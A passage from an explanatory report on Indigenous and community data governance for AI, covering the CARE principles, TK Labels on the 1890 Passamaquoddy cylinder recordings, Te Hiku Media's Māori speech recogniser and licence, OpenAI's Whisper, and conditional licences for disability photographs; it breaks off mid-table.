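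## The CARE Principles and labels attached to data

The closest international counterpart to OCAP, which is for First Nations in Canada, is CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Researchers from several countries drafted these principles at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The Alliance, an international network, published them in September 2019. The principles are too broad to guide an archivist or a programmer on what to do with a particular file. Several projects have tried to make them practical, mostly by attaching information about where the data came from and who should decide how people use it. This information helps users who want to act properly but rarely stops anyone else, and it is easily lost when somebody copies the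 data to train a model.

### The twelve sub-principles

Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2022), in *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles*, set out three sub-principles under each principle. In plainer words, they are:

| Principle | Sub-principles |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | **C1:** Governments and institutions support Indigenous peoples' own use of data for innovation and development. **C2:** Data improve planning and services, and help citizens engage with those who govern them. **C3:** Indigenous communities share fairly in any value that comes from their data. |
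| Authority to control | **A1:** Indigenous peoples have collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent when others collect or use their data. **A2:** They can get the data they need to govern themselves. **A3:** They set cultural rules for their data and help to lead decisions about access. |
| Responsibility | **R1:** Data users build relationships of respect and trust, as the people concerned define them. **R2:** They help communities to develop data skills, staff and infrastructure. **R3:** Resources go to producing data grounded in Indigenous languages and world views. |
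| Ethics | **E1:** Data do not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or portray them in terms of deficit, and the people concerned judge the harms and benefits. **E2:** Ethical processes address imbalances of power and include community representatives. **E3:** Data governance allows for future uses and harms, and records kept with the data state its origin, its purpose and any limits on reuse, including limits of consent. |

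A1 covers both individual and collective consent. CARE's authority to control also extends to how Indigenous peoples "are represented and identified within data", and E1 concerns how data portray them. But E1 is hard to apply literally. A survey that finds high rates of diabetes portrays a deficit, and the Havasupai wanted research on diabetes. E1 makes more sense if the people studied decide which unwelcome findings are useful and which are stigmatising, though outside researchers may worry about giving them that much say over a study's conclusions.

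### CARE and FAIR

The Alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, a set of principles from 2016 for managing scientific data. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. This means a dataset should have a permanent identifier and a good description, a known way for people to obtain it, a format that works with other data, and clear terms for reuse. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) points out that FAIR data do not have to be open. For example, a tribal archive could list every recording in a public catalogue but require permission to listen.

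Good descriptions also help Indigenous communities, who often cannot find data about themselves. The New York Botanical Garden has more than 20,000 specimens from Australia. Its records name the collector and the species, but not the First Nation whose land the plant came from. In *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice*, a 2025 session at the research data conference SciDataCon, Rose Barrowcliffe described an Aboriginal-led project that tested ways to identify the First Nation by geographical analysis. Until someone identifies these nations, they have no practical way to exercise authority over the specimens.

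The FAIR and CARE principles conflict when a community does not want its data reused. A catalogue entry that helps a people find its sacred songs will also help a company looking for rare recordings. Carroll and colleagues report that journal editors have asked some researchers to deposit data that they had agreed with a tribe not to share, even though the National Institutes of Health makes an exception for tribal law. A researcher can usually assess alone whether a dataset is FAIR, but assessing CARE requires talking to the people concerned.

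Researchers may respond by avoiding Indigenous data. Because the results would then ignore Indigenous peoples, Carroll and colleagues considered this as regrettable as misusing the data in a 2021 paper. They proposed that datasets mixing Indigenous and other data include a machine-readable record of origin that points to whoever can allow or refuse a use. This would make consent easier to request, but someone would still have to answer each request.

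### Local rules first

Six years after publishing the CARE principles, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued *CARE Directs Us Home*, a communiqué to everyone who uses CARE or Indigenous data. It describes CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data and gives priority to a people's own principles or procedures where they exist. OCAP is one example, and the communiqué lists others from Māori, Sámi, Aboriginal and Tribal organisations. Peoples without such rules may use CARE to tell outsiders what they expect.

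A university that has adopted CARE therefore can't treat it as a substitute for OCAP when it works with a First Nation. It also can't dismiss a complaint about samples on the grounds that researchers collected them before 2019, because the Alliance applies CARE to existing data as well as to new projects. That includes a great deal of material collected without asking permission. The communiqué leaves the choice of remedy, such as return or deletion, to each people's own rules.

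### A song from 1890

On 18 March 1890, in Calais, Maine, Noel Joseph described the Passamaquoddy snake dance and sang its song into a wax cylinder phonograph. The anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes was testing the machine before an expedition to the Southwest. He filled 36 cylinders in three days, and the 31 that remain are the oldest ethnographic field recordings known to survive, according to the Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices*. Harvard's Peabody Museum gave them to the Library in the 1970s. The Passamaquoddy learned of them only in the 1980s, and discovered that sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years, as the Maine Secretary of State's *Passamaquoddy Wax Cylinder Recordings* recounts.

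An archive with a recording like this can begin by attaching a Notice, a digital tag from Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation incorporated in the Navajo Nation. The archive does not need the community's approval to attach the basic version. The *TK Notice* (TK stands for traditional knowledge) alerts users to cultural rights and responsibilities that need attention before anyone shares or uses the material, but it does not oblige them to do anything.

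A Notice can serve as a placeholder until the community applies TK Labels. Only the community can apply these, through an authorised representative, so an Indigenous researcher cannot do so alone. The icons are standard, but each community can write its own titles and text. Passamaquoddy leaders chose three labels for the song. These appear in the Library of Congress' *Passamaquoddy description of the Snake song and dance*. Under Elihtasik ("how it is done"), users should credit the Passamaquoddy correctly. Ekehkimkewey ("educational") allows sharing for education. Under Ma yut monuwasiw ("this is not sold"), nobody should use the recording commercially, including for the profit of people who are not Passamaquoddy.

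These Labels do not bind later users either. Mukurtu, an archive platform built for Indigenous communities, tells its users that the Labels are not legally binding and do not change existing copyright. On the Library's page, the Tribe "requests that you follow its recommendations". A copyright licence would have more force, but only the copyright holder can grant one, and that is often whoever made the recording. Jane Anderson, a co-founder of Local Contexts, has described seeing non-Indigenous people become the legal owners of Indigenous photographs, films and sound recordings. Labels let a community give instructions about material it does not legally own. In Passamaquoddy People's *Passamaquoddy Traditional Knowledge Labels*, the Tribe says it considers itself the authority over the recordings, regardless of who legally owns them.

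The Tribe has real control over access, because the Library holds the files. The Library of Congress' policy *Culturally Sensitive Materials Relating to Indigenous Peoples* (September 2024) bars staff from putting culturally sensitive items online or allowing copying on site without written permission. That permission may come from the community of origin, a cultural authority or a tribal leader, but also from a "designated donor". Visitors can normally still hear such items in the reading room. The Tribe and the Peabody Museum both consented to online access for the snake song. Bangor Daily News' *The first recorded Native American songs were captured in Calais in 1890* (2019) reported that most of the other recordings would stay offline because they were sacred. This refusal limits anyone who must get a recording from the Library, but it cannot recall copies already made elsewhere.

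The Library treats material as unrestricted if a community has opened it through TK Labels, or if it has "long been publicly available without formal objections". The second condition is the policy's weak point, because a community cannot object to a recording it has never heard of, and the Passamaquoddy were in that position for years. The Library invites later objections and may take items offline in response, but other people may have copied them by then.

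Once the snake song is online, the Non-Commercial Label is a request to whoever downloads it. A company could train a commercial speech model on the audio and the Passamaquoddy transcription beside it. The Tribe could object publicly, but the Label alone would give it no grounds to sue. A model could also describe the dance without the recording, because Fewkes published an account of it in the *Journal of American Folk-lore* in 1890, and no Label on the cylinder restricts how people use that account.

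### The IEEE provenance standard

Labels depend on records that computers can exchange, but many databases have no field for the people from whom data came. The *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025), a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), covers what to record about Indigenous peoples' links to a dataset, and when, where and in what format to disclose it. Provenance means the origin of data and its later history. According to the standard's abstract, the same fields are also meant to work across different databases, so that people can still identify the data in the long term.

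Under the standard, whoever compiled a dataset containing the snake song would record the song's connection to the Passamaquoddy. The compiler decides whether to follow the standard, and a recommended practice does not by itself bind the next user. The standard covers AI more broadly than most archival rules do. Its term "data actors" includes systems and applications as well as people, and the people in charge of a system are responsible for what it does with data, according to the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025). Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group and co-led the drafting of CARE, calls provenance "the first step". An AI developer who follows the standard would at least know whom to ask, but developers who don't follow it face no penalty under it.

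### How labels get lost

No study seems to have tested whether TK Labels survive when somebody copies labelled material into an AI dataset, but the way people build these datasets gives reason to doubt it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions for training models that combine pictures and text. CommonPool's compilers took each image's address and its "alt text", the short description in a web page's code, from an archive of the web, but not the address of the page where the image appeared. If a museum puts a Label beside a photograph but not in the image file or its alt text, the compilers lose it at the first step, without anyone deciding to remove it.

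Lee and colleagues looked for signs that owners had reserved their rights in captions, text visible in the images, and metadata, where cameras and editing software store details such as the copyright holder. In a sample of about 48 million images with English captions, 1.22 million (2.55%) had some copyright notice, which suggests about 122 million in the whole collection. Nearly all of these notices were in the metadata. The team also checked 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106 (about 11%). Some notices therefore survive copying, particularly inside the file, but they did not keep the images out of the dataset.

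These figures count only surviving notices, so they cannot show how many were lost. They also come from pictures and ordinary copyright notices, not from Indigenous archives. Still, they suggest that embedding a Label, or the provenance record that IEEE recommends, in the file itself would help keep it with copies of the file. Local Contexts lets archives display Labels through a live link, which updates when the community changes the text, or as a downloaded copy, which does not. Anyone who copies the recording with a downloaded Label will keep the instructions from the day the Label was downloaded, even if the Tribe has since withdrawn its permission.

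*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) proposes a single provenance framework for all kinds of AI data, which would preserve attribution even when people repackage and combine datasets. That would solve the technical problem of lost attribution, but developers would also have to exclude data when the record requires it. A computer can't reliably decide what to exclude from free text such as "this is not sold" unless people have agreed what counts as a sale.

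### Finding knowledge that has no label

Most writing about Indigenous peoples has no Labels. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) presents software for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic literature, so that communities can check how others have represented it. The researchers, at Carleton University in Ottawa, worked with Inuit partners, including the Kitikmeot Heritage Society. They developed a list of terms in nine domains, such as food systems, governance and health, at a workshop in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, in January 2024 and in calls over nearly two years afterwards. They started with muskoxen because both Inuit and visiting scientists had a lot to say about them. Inuit partners also asked for control over how authors position them when writing about their knowledge and language.

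The team applied three methods to 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. One program picked out names of communities, organisations and places. Another converted each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and compared these with sample terms, partly to see whether authors presented Indigenous people as contributors or as passive subjects. A service based on a language model then copied out passages on ten topics, such as Inuit law and traditional territory. The team put the resulting keywords into a database of linked concepts, which it hopes will eventually inform a chatbot.

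An expert reviewed a fifth of the names and accepted about 95% of them. Sorting sentences by meaning was harder. Three experts who work closely with Indigenous communities reviewed 105 results and judged 82 useful to communities, but only 68 correctly categorised. The researchers also found that the language model sometimes invented or misattributed relationships, so people will have to check its output.

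Inuit partners shaped what the software looks for but have not yet reviewed what it found, a step the team plans for the next phase. Azin and colleagues describe their work as identifying knowledge "rather than extraction", yet the language-model service alone produced more than 64,000 excerpts. The source documents were already public, so the immediate harm is probably small. But an index of Inuit knowledge would be far more convenient for an AI developer than 31,000 pages of reports, and the researchers keep the index on their own server. Whether the community can remove an entry, and who else may copy the index, will matter more than the accuracy figures.

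### Uptake and compliance

CARE has spread widely in written policies. It has informed the code of ethics of Australia's national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies and UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, according to the SciDataCon session. It is harder to tell how many organisations follow it. In 2021 Carroll and colleagues wrote that there was no process for assessing whether a research project met the principles. They proposed a maturity model, a set of criteria by which an organisation can rate its progress, and thought it could be ready as early as 2022, whereas FAIR's had taken eight years.

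At a conference in October 2025, the developers of the CARE Data Maturity Model were still presenting draft criteria and asking for comments. The criteria cover an organisation's policies, practices, relationships and data infrastructure, and the team wanted to turn them into an online tool. No results from its use seem to have appeared. Another paper in the same session described the CARE principles as "underutilised" in environmental research, though its presenters included people trying to promote them. Earth science has done more than most fields to work out what CARE requires of a repository, and *Earth Science Data Repositories* (O'Brien, Duerr and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on implementing it. No independent audit of repositories against CARE seems to be available.

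### Whether CARE can settle a dispute

One objection to CARE is that it is too general to settle a real disagreement. Suppose a company offers to build a speech recogniser from the Passamaquoddy recordings. Only about 12% of tribal members speak the language fluently, so collective benefit may count in favour of the project, but some of the recordings are sacred, so the duty to minimise harm may count against it. People could consult all twelve sub-principles and still disagree about whether to accept the offer.

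The Alliance answers in the title of its communiqué that CARE directs people "home", to the community's own authorities and rules. On this view, the company should ask the Passamaquoddy Tribe and accept the answer. This seems a good reply to the objection that CARE is too general, because a principle can identify who decides without settling what they should decide. Two peoples might reasonably make different choices about similar recordings.

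CARE works less well when it is unclear who should decide. The Library of Congress handles conflicts between cultural authorities in the same community case by case, and CARE offers little further help. About 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, as Carroll and colleagues note, and a city hospital's records may concern members of dozens of nations. Groups with no government have a more basic problem, since they may have no authority for data users to consult. In 2021 Carroll and colleagues asked others to wait to adopt CARE for such groups until Indigenous peoples had worked out how to apply it, although they expected it to be useful later.

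The reply does not address the other objection, that CARE is voluntary. To have its decision enforced, a community still needs a law, a contract or a willing institution. Carroll and colleagues rely mainly on the research codes of Tribal Nations. One code requires researchers to consult every community and individual the work might affect, and to get their approval after full disclosure. Researchers who need access to a nation's land or members have a strong reason to comply, whether or not they have heard of CARE. A company that already has a copy of the data does not need that access, so it has less reason to comply.

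## Te Hiku Media and speech recognition for the Māori language

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, made its own recordings and kept them, whereas the Passamaquoddy depend on a library to control recordings that outsiders made. The station is a charity that belongs to five iwi (tribes), and it has archived its broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990. In 2018 it collected speech from volunteers to train a recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, and it has refused to make that data public. In 2022 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a recogniser that had learned some Māori anyway, from audio on the web.

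### Three hundred hours in ten days

By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Keoni Mahelona, who is Hawaiian, runs the station with Peter-Lucas Jones. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), he explained that the station had to build its own software because big technology companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in Māori.

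A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Transcribing an old interview takes hours, so Te Hiku wrote out phrases first and asked people to read them aloud. It began by recording elders at the station, because it wanted their support before asking anyone else. That did not produce enough speech, so it opened an online campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In the first days, Mahelona told the Northern Advocate that 400 users had recorded about an hour of speech and that the project needed about 200 hours. Within ten days, more than 2,500 people had signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

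The campaign had something like both kinds of consent. The elders backed it, and each volunteer then chose to record, on the condition that Te Hiku would use the speech only for the benefit of Māori. The radio archive is a harder case because somebody who gave an interview in the 1990s could hardly have agreed to speech recognition, and some of the speakers were born before 1930. Te Hiku, as the guardian of the recordings, decides on the speakers' behalf.

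### How accurate the recogniser is

The usual measure is the word error rate. A tester compares the program's transcript with a correct one, counts the words that the program got wrong (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Te Hiku built its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla. An abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge gives the recogniser's error rate as 14%. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the rate has fallen from 27% to 10% since the first version. The 14% and 27% figures probably come from different tests, since a phrase read aloud is much easier to transcribe than an old man telling a story.

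NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku now uses, reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the program gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) gave the 92% figure in September 2024. IEEE Spectrum, a technology magazine, still quoted both figures in May 2026, in an article that Telkom University reposted as *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Te Hiku does not seem to have published a newer figure.

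The training data has grown from about 400 hours to 5,000, though some of that is English and some is artificial. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes one version that illustrates how Te Hiku decides whether a model is good enough. The existing model tended to lose the text when a second person began to speak. A new version mostly fixed this and lowered the error rate. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, although the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

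Te Hiku's language specialists blocked the model's release. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had trained it to write "h" for every "h" sound. They fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of regional speech from the Kōrero Māori campaign and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed speech. A second fault, confusing the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, would not have delayed the release, because either word was grammatical. Because the average error rate had improved, a company that looked only at that figure would probably have released the faulty version.

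### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku sets the terms for its data and tools in a licence named after kaitiakitanga, which roughly means guardianship. It has separate versions for its transcription site Kaituhi, its pronunciation app Rongo, and the Papa Reo API, which lets other programs use its models.

Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Paetukutuku Webinar Series* (2023), a webinar notice, describes Te Hiku Media as the guardian, not the owner, of the language data it holds. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains the guardian of the API, but anyone who sends data through the API remains the guardian of that data and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Another tribe can therefore transcribe its own archive without giving up control of it. The pronunciation app Rongo processes recordings on the user's phone. If the user chooses to share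 them, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of both the recordings and the pronunciation scores.

People may get access to the API if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. The data must also benefit Māori. Mahelona's slides explain this requirement most clearly, as building Māori capability and returning benefits to the community that the data came from. He asks for more than "another research project and another publication". The Rongo licence mentions the revitalisation, preservation and promotion of the language. These criteria don't settle every case. If a foreign company offered free dictation in Māori, both speakers and the company would benefit, and Te Hiku would have to decide which benefit mattered more.

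The API licence forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (large collections of text or speech), according to Kukutai (2024). A speech recogniser makes it easy to search hours of talk for particular names or opinions, which explains the first two bans. The third protects Te Hiku's refusal to share its data. Without it, a company could run Māori broadcasts through Te Hiku's tool, keep the transcripts, and obtain the labelled speech that Te Hiku would not give it. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* explicitly forbids using the site to build Māori datasets or language models.

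The licence is also a "living" document, which Te Hiku can change as it sees fit. This partly addresses the temporality problem, because Te Hiku, as guardian, can respond to uses that nobody imagined in 2018. But volunteers who recorded phrases that year have to trust Te Hiku's later judgement, and a software developer may hesitate to rely on a service whose terms can change.

In practice, Te Hiku's licence is much stronger than a Label on an archive page, because Te Hiku holds the data and can presumably cut off anyone who misuses the API, whether or not a court would enforce every clause. No court seems to have considered the licence. It binds only people who accept it to use something of Te Hiku's, so it doesn't bind a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere.

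### Why Te Hiku declined to share its data

Te Hiku has declined requests for its data, including one to add it to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech. Common Voice is an open release, so anyone may download and reuse its recordings. Adding Te Hiku's data would have broken the promise to the volunteers, because a surveillance firm would have had the same rights to it as a Māori school. Te Hiku also could not have undone the release once people had copied the files.

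More generally, the licence recognises the value of publicly accessible tools and data but holds that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them. It says that opening everything would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". A large company with engineers and computers can turn 300 free hours of speech into a product within weeks and sell it to the people who recorded the speech, while a small Māori company might never be able to use the data.

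A critic might call it unfair that Te Hiku built its first recogniser with Mozilla's open software without contributing to the commons in return. The complaint has some force, but Mozilla chose to publish code that its programmers and volunteers had written for that purpose, while the people whose speech Te Hiku used had agreed to narrower terms. Te Hiku could not properly have widened those terms without going back to them.

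Te Hiku Media does not refuse everyone. Its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) prioritises requests from Indigenous communities and people committed to supporting them. It also links to a guide for groups that want to write their own guardianship licence.

### Whisper

OpenAI released its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 21 September 2022. It trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and published the parameters, so anyone can download and run it. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio and 338 of Hawaiian. If the language labels are right, OpenAI gathered more than four times as much Māori audio as the volunteers had read, without asking any Māori organisation.

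The hours are not directly comparable, because all the audio labelled Māori or Hawaiian in Whisper's dataset was in the translation data, which pairs recordings with English text instead of transcripts in the original language. Some of the 1,381 hours labelled Māori may also be in other languages. Software identified the languages, and OpenAI found that most of the audio labelled Welsh in the translation data was English. The largest version of Whisper got 38.5% of words wrong on a standard Māori test, compared with 4.2% in English.

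Te Hiku responded to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Its main questions were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, "who gave them access to it", and who gave the company the right to make something from the data and release the result openly (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*). OpenAI has not published the dataset, so Te Hiku can't check whether its own broadcasts are in it. Indigenous experts who spoke to Chandran (2023) for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* accepted that such tools can help revive languages, but objected to companies harvesting the data without consent.

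According to a summary of the post, Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku also trained Whisper further on its own recordings, after which the model made significantly fewer errors and added punctuation. Te Hiku still said it would not put the model into service. This refusal meant giving up more than withholding data would, because the retrained model worked better than the unmodified Whisper.

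In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, where people download Whisper, mmitchell proposed retraining the model without the Māori audio. A reply explained that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain it, and suggested that users could instead set the program never to choose Māori as the language of a transcript. That would hide the model's ability to transcribe Māori on one person's computer but leave it in every other copy. Mahelona joined the discussion to say that Te Hiku was not asking for access to the data, but wanted to know what it was and how OpenAI had obtained it.

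### What the standard test measures

Most published error rates for Māori come from FLEURS, a set of recorded sentences translated from Wikipedia into about a hundred languages. Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would a student's work. They found beginners' grammar, misplaced accents, and a sentence about heavy traffic that used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight. The sentences mention Māori people in only four places, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

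They also heard only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and some readers departed from the script. In one fifteen-word passage they quote, the speaker says five words differently from the text. A recogniser that transcribed this speaker perfectly would therefore have an error rate of 33% on the passage. Most recordings may match the text much better, but this example is a good reason not to treat Whisper's 38.5% error rate as a precise measure of how well it handles Māori.

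Te Hiku made its own test, Te Taumata, from natural speech by 37 people, and gave priority to four native speakers born before 1930. It has used the test to compare its models with Whisper and a multilingual recogniser from Meta. As Te Hiku's model got better at recognising the native speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable, and they may be right. It could also mean that the model was specialising in the speech of Te Hiku's region, which they acknowledge Te Taumata favours. Outsiders cannot easily check which explanation is right, because Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's sovereignty over its language. It does, however, work with other people who study Māori speech recognition.

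### Later models

Other developers have improved on Whisper. The figures below all come from FLEURS, which has the weaknesses just described. ElevenLabs, which sells speech software, published four of the figures to advertise its own model, Scribe.

| Model | Māori word error rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 38.5% | OpenAI |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Gemini Flash 2 (Google) | 42.3% | ElevenLabs |
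| Deepgram Nova 2 | 99.9% | ElevenLabs |
| Scribe v1 (ElevenLabs) | 15.6% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper Small Maori | 30.5% | Hugging Face |

Whisper Small Maori is the most awkward result for a policy of refusal because its maker needed nothing from Te Hiku. According to its Hugging Face page, the model is a small version of Whisper trained briefly on the Māori part of FLEURS. The extra training roughly halved the 59.5% error rate that OpenAI had reported for that size of model. The model would do less well on conversation than on the test, since its training and test data came from the same collection. Scribe has a much lower error rate still, and the companies in the comparison have had time to release better models since.

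ChatGPT writes fluent answers in the standardised Māori used in schools and on national television, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Pam, 2026). This helps learners, but it leaves out the ways the language differs from tribe to tribe.

### A voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

The 1News article *What is real?* (2025) is mainly about a project other than Te Hiku Media's. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has made a synthetic voice that speaks the dialect of the Waikato-Maniapoto tribes. Eastern and western speakers may use different forms of the same word, such as *tupuna* and *tipuna* for "ancestor". Keegan did not want a generic "pan-Māori" voice, and told 1News that other tribes could use the same process to make their own.

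The voice needed less than eight hours of recordings, so a single tribe could feasibly make one. Keegan wanted guardianship to belong to Māori "rather than the university", and found a Wellington company, Catalyst IT, to donate a year of web hosting and computing power. After that year, the guardians will need to find the money or another donor. First Nations that want to hold their own health records have a similar funding problem.

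A synthetic voice raises questions of depiction that a speech recogniser does not, because it produces sentences that nobody has said. Keegan also sees a "clear possibility" of reviving an old voice or way of speaking if enough recordings survive. Descendants might welcome hearing a lost dialect again but object to a particular ancestor's voice answering strangers' questions. If they hold the model, they can allow one and refuse the other. However, so little data is needed that an outsider could just as easily collect eight hours of somebody's broadcasts.

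### What the refusal achieved

Te Hiku still controls what is probably the best collection of labelled Māori speech, and its own language specialists oversee the tools it runs. It had attracted $15 million in funding by 2022, according to Mahelona's slides. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that it also bought a powerful computer at half price. The University of Auckland's sound archive tested Te Hiku's transcription tool in 2024. That September, the national broadcaster, RNZ, announced in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) that it would work with Te Hiku. Nobody would make money from access to the recordings, and the partners would check how well the tools handled dialects.

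It is unclear how much of this came from Te Hiku's refusal. Funders and archives may have just wanted a working tool, and might also have supported a station that published all its data. But if the data had been public, nobody would have needed Te Hiku's agreement to use it, and Te Hiku would have had much less bargaining power.

Te Hiku's refusal did not and could not stop others from modelling the Māori language, because Te Hiku controls only its own recordings, which it guards on behalf of five tribes. Māori also speak on other stations and in their own videos, and a tribe in the south may want companies to have its speech. Te Hiku gets nothing from a model trained on web audio.

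### Whether closed data holds the language back

The main argument against Te Hiku's policy is that a small language needs to work in the software people already use. About 30% of New Zealanders know more than a few words of Māori, but only 4.3% speak it fluently. A teenager who can dictate messages in English but not in Māori will probably use English, and an excellent speech recogniser on a tribal station's website does little to change that.

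OpenAI's paper on Whisper gives a rough idea of how much Te Hiku's data would have helped the model recognize Māori. Whisper trained on between 266 and 382 hours of transcribed speech in each of Norwegian, Romanian, Hungarian and Malay, which is about what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days. Its largest version got between 9% and 17% of words wrong in those languages on FLEURS, less than half the Māori error rate. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing the data, because Malay and Norwegian have close relatives with far more audio in the dataset, and the poor Māori test recordings raise the Māori error rate. Still, Whisper would probably have been considerably better at Māori with Te Hiku's data.

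Some people working on Hawaiian, which is related to Māori, have preferred to improve OpenAI's Whisper. Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues (2024), who include staff of the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, trained a separate language model on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text. Whisper produces several possible transcripts, and the second model helps pick the one most like real Hawaiian. The gain in accuracy was small but statistically significant. Because OpenAI had released Whisper openly, the researchers could do this whatever they thought of how the company got its training audio.

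Te Hiku replies partly that bad Māori in popular software does harm, because learners will copy it and other developers will reuse it. Alone, this is a weak defence of closed data, since better data is the obvious remedy for bad output. Its stronger reply is about who checks the result. Jones told RNZ that global companies such as Google set a much lower standard for Māori pronunciation, and that their lack of proficient Māori speakers was an even bigger problem. Te Hiku's own model began to write *haka mua* despite excellent data. Te Hiku caught the mistake because people who knew the dialect read the transcripts and had the power to stop the release.

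A company could let speakers decide when a model is fit to release without itself owning their data. For the Māori voice in its Maps app, Google made the Māori Language Commission the initial guardian of the word list and planned to hand the role to a wider group of custodians, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. But the Commission is a government body, and looking after a word list gives it far less power than deciding when to release a model. Te Hiku's licence would allow an arrangement closer to this, in which a phone maker paid to use the recogniser and the recordings stayed in Kaitaia. That would bring the Māori language into ordinary software on Te Hiku's terms, but only if the phone maker thought the language worth paying for.

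## Conditional licences for disability images and African-language data

Te Hiku Media can set terms for its recordings because it has never published them. Some other communities want developers to have their data, but only on certain conditions. Three disability organisations recently wrote conditions for photographs of their members, and researchers in Africa have drafted two licences with more demanding terms for rich foreign companies than for local users. These licences give a community more choice than yes or no, but there is little sign so far that they have changed how anyone uses the data.

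### Photographs from three disability organisations

Image generators often depict disabled people badly. According to Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025), earlier versions of Microsoft's generator drew people with dwarfism as fantasy characters and showed blindness as a person in a blindfold. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) lists other faults that disability experts looked for in pictures of people with dwarfism, such as adults who look like infants and women or children with beards. Better photographs might correct this, which gives disabled people a reason to supply training data, but they also have reasons to withhold it. People have already used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content, as Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) note in *Terms of Care*.

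Choksi and colleagues worked with three advocacy organisations. One, in Kenya, serves people with visual impairments. The other two represent people with dwarfism, one in the Global South and one in the United States. Each had agreed to collect 400 annotated photographs of its members for a wider project, which Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) describe in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. The organisations were paid for three to four months' work, according to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026).

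Their contracts also required them to release the photographs openly, so once they had signed, they could choose the conditions but presumably not whether to publish. *Terms of Care* has five authors, three of whom work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a use for such data because it has been retraining its image generator on disability. An interested party therefore helped to set the options, though that doesn't make the project bad for the organisations, which also want better pictures.

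The researchers first interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes. They then held a 90-minute webinar to teach all three leads about copyright, licences and Hugging Face. Finally, each lead spent an hour filling in a worksheet. The lead first chose between two standard copyright licences published by the non-profit Creative Commons. Under CC0, the owner gives up all rights to the work. CC BY-SA lets anyone reuse and adapt the work, even commercially, as long as they give credit and release their adaptations on the same terms, a condition known as share-alike. The lead then added or rewrote clauses on credit, allowed uses, restrictions and community values.

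All three leads chose CC BY-SA, because they associated credit and share-alike with keeping control. Their other choices differed.

| Organisation | Uses it wanted | Uses it barred |
|---|---|---|
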